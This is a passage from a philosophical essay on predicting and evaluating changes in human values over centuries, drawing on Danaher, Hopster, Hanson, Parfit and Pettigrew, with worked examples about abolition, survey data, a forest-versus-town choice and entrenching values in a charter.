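On his account, a set of values has four parts: a list of good and bad things, a list of the beings who matter, a ranking of both, and an attitude towards what is good, such as maximising it or protecting it. Most change happens in the first three. The end of slavery added people to the list of beings who matter, or raised their rank on it, and fascism did the reverse. As industrial societies became less religious, many people stopped considering contraception wrong.

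Danaher sorts the methods for studying such changes into three groups:

- *Logical space methods* chart the forms a value can take. Equality can mean equal opportunities or equal outcomes, and a society can score high or low on each, which gives four kinds of society. Adding freedom and well-being makes the chart larger, though some combinations may be impossible to achieve.
- *Causal methods* use history, comparisons between cultures, and experiments to find out which conditions produce which values. Japan, where people use and accept robots more than in most Western countries, may show how attitudes elsewhere will change.
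- *Collective intelligence methods* organise groups to do this work. A lone author tends to follow one technology to one conclusion. Danaher's groups first produce ideas separately, then criticise them, and only then agree on a result.

His own model adapts a theory by the historian Ian Morris, who thinks a society's values depend on how it captures energy. Foragers have a precarious food supply, so they share, and they tolerate a fair amount of violence. Farmers, who rely on heavy labour and inherited land, accept steep hierarchies, often including slavery, and highly value women's sexual purity. Societies that burn fossil fuels favour political and gender equality and tolerate little violence.

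Danaher replaces energy with intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve problems. He draws a triangle whose corners are societies that rely entirely on individual, collective or artificial intelligence. People who rely on individual intelligence value freedom and personal responsibility, and people who rely on collective intelligence value solidarity and common ownership. Where machines do all the important thinking, people value leisure, play and abundance. Every real society lies somewhere inside the triangle and moves towards a corner as it invests in technology for that kind of intelligence.

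Danaher admits that the model is too simple and relies on a single technological cause. It also implies that communication networks such as the internet should move a society towards solidarity, but many people think the internet has made public life more divided. The triangle is more useful for suggesting futures to consider than for predicting which is likely.

There are also far too many possible futures to consider them all. Some aren't worth considering, such as Danaher's example of a world where the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, offers a test for excluding such cases. A change is a *realistic possibility* if nothing we know rules it out and we have some positive reason to think it could happen, such as a historical precedent or a mechanism we understand. The knee-scratching world passes the first part but fails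 the second. The imagined society of the year 3000, whose citizens have no interest in personal freedom, probably passes both. Danaher notes that Buddhist communities usually deny or play down the value of the individual self, which is at least a partial precedent.

Hopster also objects to Danaher's reliance on lists of goods that philosophers already recognise. New values can emerge, such as sustainability, which became widely shared only in the last decades of the twentieth century. Values can also disappear. People in England condemned illegitimate birth until the early twentieth century, but hardly anyone there now thinks it matters morally. Because values often develop in response to the problems a society faces, Hopster suggests asking what the main problems of the coming decades will be.

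When a decision depends on the forecast, he recommends starting with the changes that would do the most harm and then checking whether they are realistic. Climate scientists have called a collapse of the Atlantic Gulf Stream this century highly unlikely, but it would be so damaging that governments should plan for it anyway. The adviser could likewise ask what would ruin Programme B. One possibility is that society stops valuing open argument, which has many precedents. However, she also needs to know how probable this is to decide on the charter, and the test doesn't provide an estimate.

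### Whether slavery had to end

In the eighteenth century, British ships carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than those of any other nation. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. If deep economic or social forces made abolition inevitable, a well-informed observer in 1750 might have predicted it, and we might use similar forces to predict the values of 2300. If abolition depended on accidents, the values of 2300 may be harder to predict because they may depend on accidents that haven't happened yet.

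Abolition came after the industrial revolution had begun, and Danaher thinks this was probably not a coincidence, because machines removed some of the need for slave labour. The historian Eric Williams gave a different economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that Britain turned against slavery as its West Indian plantations declined.

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that abolition was much more contingent than this. He relies on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who examines in *Moral Capital* (2006) why an organised campaign began in Britain in the 1780s. Many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without trying to end it. Brown thinks the American Revolution changed this. The British pointed out that the rebels demanded liberty while holding slaves, and the Americans replied that British merchants had supplied the slaves. Slavery became a test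 of each side's virtue, and after losing the war, Britons could restore their moral reputation by opposing slavery. If the colonies had stayed in the empire, British reformers would have faced a larger and more powerful group of slaveholders.

MacAskill adds that abolition was expensive. In 1833 the British government agreed to pay slave owners £20 million, about 40% of its annual spending, which would hardly have been necessary if slavery were already worthless. Industrialisation also increased demand for slave labour in some places. Lancashire's mills needed cotton, and the enslaved population of the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. The Dutch had one of the world's most commercial economies but no comparable popular campaign, and kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. France abolished colonial slavery in 1794, restored it under Napoleon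 in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848.

Someone who believes in deep forces can make the broader claim that literacy, newspapers, elected governments and revolts by enslaved people would have ended slavery sooner or later, and can point out that every country in the Americas had abolished it by 1888. But unlike farming, which began independently in several places, abolition spread partly from one country to others, as Britain used its navy and diplomats to put pressure on them. So there is little evidence of what would have happened without the British campaign.

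Brown's account seems to show that the timing of abolition was contingent. It is harder to tell whether slavery would still be legal in much of the world today if the campaign had failed. Someone in 1750 who correctly predicted the end of slavery could easily have been wrong about the date by a century, a difference that would have mattered greatly to the millions of people enslaved in the meantime.

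### Whether societies are converging

Since 1981, researchers for the World Values Survey have asked people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, politics and work. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), which covers societies with 85% of the world's population, the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the results to place countries on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from *survival values*, which put physical and economic security first, to *self-expression values*, which include tolerance, trust and a wish to take part in decisions.

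Inglehart and Welzel found that industrialisation tends to move a country along the first scale, and the later shift from factories to services and knowledge work tends to move it along the second. They considered these changes roughly predictable. But countries with a Protestant, Orthodox, Islamic or Confucian past remained in distinct groups even when their economies developed, so their values could change in the same direction and still differ.

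In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed survey answers given by 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that national values had moved further apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries, however, had become more similar.

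This doesn't refute Inglehart and Welzel. If one country's score for tolerance rises from 40 to 80 while another's rises from 30 to 40, both have become more tolerant, but the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 40. The gap will close if the second country is just developing later, but it may last if it comes from the countries' different histories. Forty years of surveys aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. In either case, the adviser shouldn't assume that the rest of the world will come to share the values of present-day Western Europe.

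### Changed minds and new generations

Average opinion in a country can shift because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey compared these explanations in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020). They used the American General Social Survey, whose interviewers questioned groups of people three times each, over overlapping four-year periods between 2006 and 2014.

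Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. If a man supports the death penalty in his first interview and opposes it in his second, his third answer can help show whether he changed his mind. If he did, the third answer should be closer to the second than to the first. If he has a settled view and only wavered, or misunderstood the question, the first answer should predict the third about as well as the second does. The results mostly fitted settled views better, and most of the changes people reported didn't last. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and on questions about much-discussed issues and public behaviour.

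A slow change of mind might not show up in four years. Opinion can also move too fast for new generations to explain it. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, which means many people who had opposed it must have come to support it.

Where Kiley and Vaisey's pattern holds, forecasting over a few decades becomes easier. Suppose a country's adults are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 79, and 70% of those under 50 hold a certain belief, compared with 40% of those over 50, which makes 55% overall. In thirty years, today's younger half will be the older half. If they keep their views and the new adults agree with them, the figure will rise to 70%. If only 40% of the new adults hold the belief, it will stay at 55%. A survey taken now therefore tells the adviser what about half of the adults in 2056 will believe. In sixty years, every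 adult will be someone who is a child today or not yet born, so the survey will cover none of them.

Asking people how they expect to change may not help. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson report studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants rated how much they valued things such as security and success, then answered again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years. At every age, people predicted less change over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered from the same decade of life. In another study, participants would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now.

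This method can miss change when people expect their values to shift but don't know in which direction. A woman might rate tradition at 5 out of 10 and think she is equally likely to rate it at 3 or 7 in ten years. Her best single guess is still 5, which the researchers would count as a prediction of no change, even though she is sure her rating will move by two points. People may also exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and his colleagues checked this for personality, using a survey that had followed people for about ten years, but had no similar check for values. Kiley and Vaisey's finding that most attitudes are fairly stable gives some reason to suspect exaggeration, although they studied different questions over a shorter period.

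*Predicting what future people value*, a forum essay, mentions the illusion as a warning against assuming that our descendants will share our values. The warning seems right even if the illusion is smaller than the experiment suggests, because a society's values can change a great deal even when its individual members hardly change theirs.

### Competition between cultures

People learn most of what they know by copying others, especially people with high status. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that building up knowledge this way explains humanity's success better than individual intelligence does. Norms compete in this process, and a norm doesn't have to be morally good to win. It may spread because its followers have more children, conquer their neighbours or are imitated by them. *Predicting what future people value* points to earlier work by Bostrom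 and the economist Robin Hanson on how a race to settle space could favour ruthless settlers over compassionate ones. When a reader asked what the field had achieved, its author granted that this work had raised important considerations but made no successful predictions.

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that competition between cultures used to keep norms useful and no longer does. He compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver corrects its course quickly enough for the speed and the bends. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that changed slowly. War, famine and disease tested them often, and when one of them adopted harmful norms, its neighbours soon replaced it. Three things have changed since then:

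- *Less variety.* Nations absorbed the peasant cultures, and a single worldwide elite culture now dominates the nations.
- *Weaker selection.* Peace, health and wealth mean that cultures hardly ever die out.
- *Faster change.* The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and activists whom we admire as heroes push for new norms without regard to whether those norms help a culture survive.

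Hanson's argument concerns norms that most people have to share, such as those about marriage, schooling and status. He expects these to become *maladaptive*, meaning that groups that follow them tend to shrink or disappear. The main sign is falling birth rates, and he also suspects that rising mental illness and excessive spending on education and medicine are part of the same problem. He doesn't extend the argument to technology and business, which keep improving because firms can try out new products and methods one at a time, and the bad ones fail.

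Hanson calls this process cultural drift. It differs from *value drift*, which is change in values that is not guided by good reasons, or that earlier people would reject even on reflection. If a society adopted smaller families after careful, well-informed discussion, that might be cultural drift in Hanson's sense, but it would not be value drift.

Jackson and Medvedev's evidence of divergence counts against part of Hanson's argument. If they are right, national values have been moving apart on some of the questions where he sees a single culture. He could reply that he is describing elites, while the survey covers whole populations. But the survey suggests that the world has more variety left than he allows.

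Hanson's long-range forecast is also very sensitive to its assumptions. He says that small religious groups such as the Amish have been doubling every twenty years and would come to dominate the world in a few centuries. If today's roughly 400,000 Amish kept doubling at that rate, they would number about 6.5 billion after 280 years, but if they doubled only every forty years, they would number about 51 million. For his forecast to hold, they would also have to keep their values. A reader of the forum essay *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* thought that some of them would turn liberal and split off as their numbers grew. Descendants of the Puritans who sailed on the Mayflower make up about a tenth of the American population by some counts, according to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, and few of them live as Puritans.

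Hanson expects the world's population to peak and then fall, and innovation to come to a halt. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, whose author had interviewed him, accepts much of his argument but considers this the weakest part. Hanson relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who presents his results as a possibility, not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economic research. Machines might also do the work of the missing people, though Hanson doubts that human-level AI will be cheap enough in time.

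A more basic objection is that "maladaptive" does not mean "bad". Hanson thinks we may be returning to the habits of our foraging ancestors, with more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war and domination. Most people would welcome several of these changes even if they made a culture less likely to last. Hanson also suggests that reviving poverty, war and disease might make cultures more adaptive again, though he accepts that this would do severe harm. If making cultures more adaptive could do that much harm, the adviser can't use survival as her standard of value.

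*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks who would be worse off if the Amish replaced us. Selection normally works by replacing one culture with a more successful one, so from an impartial evolutionary point of view nothing has gone wrong. Hanson replied in the comments that we would be worse off, because we value things about our culture that its successors would discard. He added that the fall of such a widespread culture would probably do damage everywhere.

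That reply makes his argument more modest but more convincing. In *Our Big Oops* he writes that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants should want those descendants to last. A value does no good in 2400 if the last people who held it died in 2300. The adviser can accept this without thinking that whatever survives is good. If she does, she has a reason to ask how each value she hopes to pass on would fare against others, and whether its supporters would have children, win converts or do neither.

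### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to check, and even when they were precise, it could be difficult to find out what had happened. Most existing results concern technology. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), Fye and colleagues found that about 38 or 39% of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more. In a review of forecasts that experts made in 1967 for the year 2000, about 80% of those on computers and communication were judged correct, but fewer than half of those in any other field were. Nobody seems to have a collection of checked forecasts reaching more than a century ahead.

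David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt discuss the problem in *What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an entry in an essay competition about the book, the difficulties they raise include incomplete data and nonlinear dynamics, where small differences grow into large ones.

Bernard has also tested a way of estimating long-term effects from early results. For example, a researcher might use children's school attendance after one year to predict their income after ten. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, he applied the method to the Colombian government's payments to poor families for keeping their children in school. It predicted effects well over five years but poorly over ten, because fewer useful early measurements were available for the longer period. A later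 paper of the same name, by Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), compared such predictions with the real results of nine long-running trials and found that the predictions tended to be too low. Changes in a whole society's values are much harder to study than these trials, which were controlled experiments with good records.

Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* estimates how quickly a planner should lose confidence. The planner begins by assuming that a programme will make no difference to the distant future, and then receives an estimate that it will do, for example, 100 units of good. The less reliable the estimate, the closer she should stay to her starting assumption. In the standard version of this calculation, the share of the estimate she should keep is

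variance of her starting beliefs / (variance of her starting beliefs + variance of the estimate's error)

Under Rethink Priorities' preferred figures, she should keep 10% of the estimate after 561 years and 1% after 6,168. Rethink Priorities describes these figures as a best case and highly uncertain. Both fit the curve 1/(1 + t/62), where t is the number of years. If the curve holds at other dates, she should keep about 67% of an estimated effect at 30 years, 17% at 300 and 2% at 3,000. These percentages apply to the size of a programme's effects, not the chance that a forecast of values is right, but they give a rough idea of how quickly confidence should fall.

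For 2056, the adviser can forecast particular attitudes in particular countries. If young people differ sharply from their parents on a private matter, and the gap has lasted through several surveys, she might reasonably be 70 or 80% confident that average opinion will move towards the young. She should be less confident about much-discussed issues. In 1996, for example, few Americans would have predicted public opinion on same-sex marriage in 2022.

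By 2326, every adult now alive will have died, and several generations will have grown up under conditions we can't foresee. She can still use Hopster's test to list realistic changes and give reasons for thinking some more likely than others. But her estimate of the chance that values will improve might reasonably range from 20% to 80%. With the scores already used for Programme C, leaving the matter open would then be worth between 28 and 82, compared with 40 for the charter. She can't choose between them using the forecast alone, so she needs other reasons.

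A forecaster looking 3,000 years ahead has almost no basis for predicting the direction in which values will change. People who lived 3,000 years ago loved their children, resented cheats and feared pain, and a forecaster at that time could have guessed that we would too, but nobody could have foreseen the idea of universal human rights. Some of our concerns will probably last if our descendants still have bodies and minds like ours, but whether they will is a guess about technology. A programme whose value depends on what people will want in the year 5000 should therefore get very little credit for that value.

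## Choosing whose values to judge the future by

Even if the adviser knew exactly what people in 2326 would care about, she would still have to decide whether to judge their world by their values, by ours or by some other standard. The same problem arises within a single life, where it is easier to think about because the person who chooses also lives with the result.

### One person whose values change

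In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard her husband as only "his corrupted later self". In middle age he changes his mind and tells her that he releases her from the promise.

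Normally the person who received a promise can cancel it. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. A wife whose husband made her promise to refuse him cigarettes might ignore his later begging, because addiction clouds his judgement, but the Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that the Russian's wife might still refuse him, because the young man she made the promise to has in a sense gone. He describes the two men as *successive selves*, much as historians divide one country's past into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and Tudor England.

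Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the same reasoning undermines the young man's plan. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance, because nobody can bind someone else by a promise. Twenty years will have changed the wife as well, so her younger self's promise may no longer bind her. And if her husband's change of heart counts as a death, she is now his widow, but the document requires his wife's consent. Beck also argues, more seriously, that the husband still has many of the young man's memories and character traits, so he should keep some of the right to release her.

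Our sympathy for the wife may also depend on which values she is defending. Suppose instead that the young man despises the peasants and makes her promise never to let him give them anything. In middle age he becomes generous. Few people would admire her for keeping the promise. In both versions, we may be siding with the better values rather than the earlier ones.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) looks for a rule that gives neither the present self nor the future self complete control. He had spent years unsure whether to adopt a child, partly because becoming a parent might change what he valued. He treats a person as a company made up of the person's past, present and future selves, with the present self as its temporary chief executive. To score an option, the present self imagines the life that would follow from it and takes a weighted average of the scores that each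 self in that life would give it.

One of his examples is Aneri, who is choosing between joining the police and working in conservation. She doesn't much like conformity, but there is evidence that police training leads people to value it more. With the numbers Pettigrew uses, she would score the conservation job at 6 now and always. Her past and present selves score a police career at 2, but the officer she would become scores it at 18. If her future self gets a weight of *w*, the police career is worth

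2(1 − w) + 18w

which is more than 6 when *w* is above one-quarter. If her past, present and future selves all get equal weight, she should join the police.

Equal weights have a much worse problem, which Pettigrew calls the Stoic objection. Suppose Aneri lives under an oppressive government. She can campaign for a fairer society, which she would always score at 6, or she can train herself to love the present one, which she scores at 2 now and would later score at 18. With equal weights, learning to love oppression scores about 7.3 and campaigning scores 6. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. He thinks rationality alone does little to determine the weights, but that we can reasonably give more weight to selves who share our memories or values, or whose sacrifices we have benefited from. A future self who had come to love oppression would then get very little weight.

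*Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a blog post by Pettigrew on Open for Debate, notes that similar problems face whole societies when they try to shape the far future. His solution to the Stoic objection, which gives future selves less weight the more their values differ from present ones, is harder to defend for societies. A Jamaican planter in 1750 who applied it to later people would have given the least weight to those who thought slavery was wrong. A society needs to assess later values by something other than how much they differ from its own.

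### Four standards

The adviser could judge a future by any of these:

- *Present values*, meaning the held values of people alive now.
- *Future people's values*, meaning the held values of those who will live in that future.
- *Ideal reflection*, meaning what anyone would value if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned without mistakes and had considered every argument.
- *An independent standard*, meaning what is good whatever anyone thinks, even after ideal reflection.

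One reason to use present values is that people usually want what they care about to happen even if they later stop caring about it. When Parfit was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he would later stop wanting it. Someone who opposes torture wants nobody to torture people in 2326, whatever the public thinks of torture by then. But the planter could have defended his values in the same way. By his standard, the end of slavery made the world worse, and he had good reason to prevent it. We can answer that our values are better than his, but then we are relying on more than the fact that they are ours.

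Future people seem better placed than we are to judge whether their world suits them. Pettigrew imagines Erik, whose pension scheme lets him pay an extra £50 now for a trip to a theme park full of terrifying rides when he is 90. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't enjoy it at 90, so it would be silly for him to buy it based on his present tastes. But if we always defer to future people, we have to approve of any indoctrination that works. A regime that taught every child to adore it would score very well, and more thorough teaching would raise its score.

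An adviser who judges by ideal reflection could condemn both the planter and the regime, since their supporters might change their minds if they understood what they were doing to people. The adviser would not need to assume that there are moral facts beyond what people would think in the best conditions. But people may reach different conclusions even in those conditions. Suppose one woman starts out caring most about loyalty to her family and another about fairness to strangers. Both could learn every relevant fact, remove every inconsistency from their views and still disagree. The adviser would then have two scores for the same future and no way to choose between them.

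An independent standard would settle such disagreements, and it fits how people usually think about cruelty, which seems bad even if everybody comes to accept it. Pettigrew rejects as implausible the strong version, on which there is a single correct set of scores for everything. Someone could defend a more modest version, on which cruelty is bad for everyone, without fixing exactly how much adventure is worth giving up for security. The more serious difficulty is that we may never find out what the standard is. If it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, everyone could be wrong about it, including people who are certain enough to impose their view of it on others.

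The adviser doesn't have to treat all four as rivals. She can believe that ideal reflection or an independent standard determines how good a future is, and use present and future values as evidence. She has to start from her own judgement because she has nothing else to start from. She would have a reason to change her mind if she learned that people in 2326 would disagree with her because they had discovered something, but not if they would disagree because somebody had drugged the water supply. So she needs to know how future people will form their values as well as what those values will be.

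### Weighing two sets of values

Suppose a government has to decide whether to preserve an old forest or let people settle it. People today love the forest, but they will gradually lose interest in it whatever the government does. The two generations would score the options like this:

| Option | Present values | Later values |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the forest | 10 | 3 |
| Settle it | 4 | 7 |

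If present values get a weight of *w* and later values get the rest, preserving the forest is worth 10*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 7*w*. Settling it is worth 4*w* + 7(1 − *w*), or 7 − 3*w*. Preserving it is worth more if present values get more than 40% of the weight.

The calculation works only if both generations' scores are on the same scale. Suppose we learn that later people feel everything twice as strongly as we had assumed, so their scores should be 6 and 14. They still prefer settlement by the same ratio, but preservation now wins only if present values get more than 57% of the weight. We could give every generation's best option a 10 and its worst a 0, but then people who barely cared about the forest would count as much as people who had devoted their lives to it.

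Still, weighting is a reasonable compromise in this case. The later values are fixed in advance, so the government can treat them as a fact about the world and debate how much they should count.

### When the choice shapes the later values

Now suppose the government's decision affects what later people care about. If it preserves the forest, children will grow up walking in it and come to love it, but if it builds a town there, they will grow up loving the town.

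| Option | Present values | Values of people raised near the forest | Values of people raised in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the forest | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Settle it | 4 | 2 | 9 |

Whichever option the government chooses, the people who grow up with it will be glad. It can't find out what later people will want and then act on it, because what they will want depends on what it does. The weight that present values need also depends on which later people it consults:

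- If it uses the values of people raised near the forest for both options, preservation wins whatever the weights.
- If it uses the townspeople's values for both, preservation needs present values to have more than 50% of the weight.
- If it judges each option by the people who would live with it, preservation needs only about 14%.

Pettigrew uses the last method and thinks such choices pose no special problem. He imagines two meals. In the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you eat the sorbet. In the second, you take a pill that makes you hate the sorbet and hate the ice cream only slightly less, and then you eat the ice cream. After either pill you would prefer the ice cream, but you should obviously choose the first meal, because you would love what you were eating. It doesn't matter what you would think of the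 dish you didn't get.

This seems right for desserts, where enjoyment is the point, but less convincing when we use people's values to judge whether something is worth having. Suppose a building company pays for school lessons that praise the town, and the townspeople's score for it rises from 9 to 18. The streets and houses are the same, but preservation now wins only if present values get more than 62.5% of the weight. By spending a little more on lessons, the company could raise that threshold further. Pettigrew could give less weight to people whose values are very different from ours, but that would again protect the planter from his critics. Weighting always gives the government an answer, but the government must first decide which later values deserve any weight.

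### Telling legitimate from illegitimate change

One simple test is whether people approve of a change after it has happened. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea that governments should "nudge" people towards better choices without removing any options, would allow a nudge if the person would agree to it afterwards, given time to reflect, full information and no biases. Open for Debate's *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021), another of Pettigrew's posts, describes how this can go wrong. Suppose he would rather stay childless, but the government uses subliminal messages or emotional blackmail to push him into adopting. He comes to love the child and, even after careful reflection, is sincerely glad, so the government's manipulation passes the test.

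Requiring his approval beforehand as well would rule out that case but allow another. Suppose he now scores parenthood at 9 and childlessness at 8, and would keep scoring childlessness at 8 if he never had children. If he became a parent, he would score parenthood at 3 and childlessness at 1. He would welcome the push both before and after, because he would prefer parenthood each time, but he would end up with a life he valued at 3 instead of one he would have valued at 8.

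Writers on *adaptive preferences* look instead at what caused people to want what they want. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People often stop wanting what they can't have without noticing why. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less. One way to check for these unnoticed changes is to give people the option they lacked. The townspeople may give the forest a 3 because they have never seen one. If they still gave it a 3 after a month in another forest, their opinion would deserve more weight. The people raised near the forest should try living in a town, too.

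However, adapting to circumstances isn't always a bad sign. A runner who loses a leg and takes up chess has adapted to what she can do, but her love of chess isn't a mistake. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader reserves the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in bad conditions, and that she would probably give up in better ones. This definition excludes the runner's love of chess. But it relies on an account of flourishing, so the adviser can't use it to avoid choosing a standard of value.

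In *1. Premise one*, the opening argument of a series of essays on value change, Ammann (2023) distinguishes three kinds of change. A person can *replace* a value, as when someone stops eating meat because she has come to think that animals matter morally. She can *develop* a new one, as when someone who values courage comes to value compassion as well. Or she can *refine* one, as when someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things decides that it also rules out misleading people with true ones. Ammann excludes "pretend" changes, such as acting against one's values at gunpoint. The next premise in the series is that some genuine changes are legitimate and others are not.

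Knowing which of the three kinds a change belongs to doesn't show whether it is legitimate. For example, propaganda can refine people's idea of loyalty until it includes informing on their neighbours. Ammann takes two more helpful ideas from other philosophers. L. A. Paul writes about *transformative experiences*, such as becoming a parent, which change people in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. A test that required people to know exactly what they would become would therefore rule out much of ordinary life. Agnes Callard describes *aspiration*, in which people guide themselves towards a value they only partly understand. Someone who wants to appreciate fine cooking can't yet taste what is good about it, but she senses that there is something to learn. This suggests judging legitimacy by whether people could steer the change, meaning they could hear objections, turn back, or reach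 a conclusion their teachers didn't intend.

Education is a difficult case because small children can't steer their own upbringing and have few settled values to consult. But schools can give them more control as they grow. A school might explain why some people loved the forest and why others needed houses, and let pupils argue with the teacher. Such a school could change its pupils a great deal and still pass. A school that punishes pupils for giving the wrong answer fails, even if the answers it teaches are correct.

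Propaganda usually passes the test of later approval but fails this one, because it works by keeping people from hearing the other side. An emotional appeal isn't necessarily propaganda. British abolitionists circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed captives lying in packed rows below deck. It horrified people, but they also learned something important about the trade from it, and the slave traders were free to respond.

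Prosperity can change people's values without anyone trying to persuade them. Inglehart and Welzel found that values shifted towards self-expression as economies developed. If no good reason guided that shift, it is value drift, even if the result is pleasant. But security may let people consider good reasons that they were previously too hungry or frightened to think about. Richer people usually have more options, so they are less likely to stop wanting things because they can't have them, as the fox did with the grapes. They may still undervalue things they no longer come across, such as neighbours who depend on one another. Knowing that prosperity caused a change therefore doesn't show whether the change was legitimate. The adviser would learn more from whether people could still defend their new values after finding out what had caused them.

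These tests would exclude the extra enthusiasm that the building company paid for, and bring the town's score back from 18 to 9. But they may not be enough to decide between the forest and the town, because both could have honest schools and well-travelled inhabitants who were glad to live where they did. The government would then have to rely on its own judgement about which life was better, and people today prefer the forest by 10 to 4.

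### How generations differ from selves

Pettigrew's selves all belong to one person, but humanity is made up of separate people. Parfit asks whether we may impose a hardship on a child, either for the child's own greater benefit in adult life or for a similar benefit to his younger brother. Most people think it matters who benefits, since a sacrifice for somebody else may be unfair. When we average scores across generations, we treat a loss to people in 2026 as if a gain to people in 2326 made up for it.

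Critics have claimed that utilitarians can add up gains and losses in this way only if mankind is a kind of giant person. Parfit agrees that it isn't one, but thinks utilitarians can reply that less suffering is better no matter who suffers. That may justify adding up suffering across generations, but it is much less clear that it justifies averaging people's opinions about what matters. Giving each person equal weight would also leave present values with almost no influence. If 8 billion people are alive now and a trillion live later, present values get less than 1% of the weight, far below the 40% needed at first to preserve the forest. Equal weighting would then be almost the same as deferring to future people, so it would reward indoctrination too.

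Consent is another difference between one life and many generations. The Russian's older self can at least remember agreeing to the plan, and Pettigrew can agree to become a parent knowing that it may change him. We can't ask future people to agree to what we do on their behalf. Beck's objection that nobody can bind someone else by a promise is therefore stronger between generations than within one life. But it doesn't favour either side in the dispute about the forest, since nobody born later will have agreed to the forest or the town. Asking what they would have agreed to doesn't settle the dispute either, because that depends on their values, which depend on what we choose.

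Finally, the people raised near the forest would be different individuals from those raised in the town, so the non-identity problem arises here too. Crespi (2011), in *What's Wrong With Dumping Radioactive Wastes in the Ocean?*, concludes from this problem that, on conventional ethical premises, we have no obligations to future generations. Defining benefits in terms of people's values instead of their happiness doesn't avoid the problem, since, as the philosopher Partridge notes, it arises in the same way whether a benefit means happiness, getting what one prefers or having one's rights respected.

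This also affects the tests of legitimate change. When a government manipulates an adult, we can compare his values before and after, and he can complain about what it did to him. A child born into an indoctrinated society has no earlier values to compare, and without that society she would never have existed. So the adviser has to examine how a society brings up its children and whether its members can question what they have learned. The adviser can still say that a society of contented, indoctrinated people is worse than an equally large society of free ones, even if it is worse for nobody. But she can't base that judgement on whether people approve of the way they live, because both populations may.

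## Deciding which present values, if any, should bind future people

Programme C would write one of today's values into a charter that later generations could hardly amend. The adviser has reason to be wary of it, because today's values may be wrong and she can't predict whether later ones will be better. But she can't avoid influencing future people, because every generation learns its first values from adults it didn't choose and inherits laws it never voted for. She has to decide which values, if any, to pass on in a form that is hard to reject.

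### How hard each kind of binding is to undo

| Way of passing on a value | Who can undo it | What undoing it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Anyone who hears a better argument | Admitting a mistake |
| Education | Pupils once they grow up, and later teachers | Years of rethinking, sometimes a break with family |
| Endowment (a fund tied to one purpose) | Courts or the legislature | A fight with whoever lives on the money |
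| Ordinary law | A majority in the legislature | Time, votes and the resistance of those who benefit |
| Entrenched constitution | A large majority, often in several bodies at once | Decades of campaigning, or a revolution |
| Value lock-in | Perhaps nobody, or only rulers who don't want to | Possibly more than anyone can pay |

Endowments can last for centuries, and some outlive their purpose. The City of London founded one in 1282 to maintain its bridges, and according to the blog post *Perpetual Foundations* (2020) it still does, though it now pays for other projects too. In nineteenth-century Huntingdonshire, another still paid for a yearly lecture against witchcraft, which was no longer a crime. A man can also leave his wife money on condition that she smokes five cigarettes a day. Lam notes in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that we let dead people direct trillions of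 dollars even though we refuse to give them political power.

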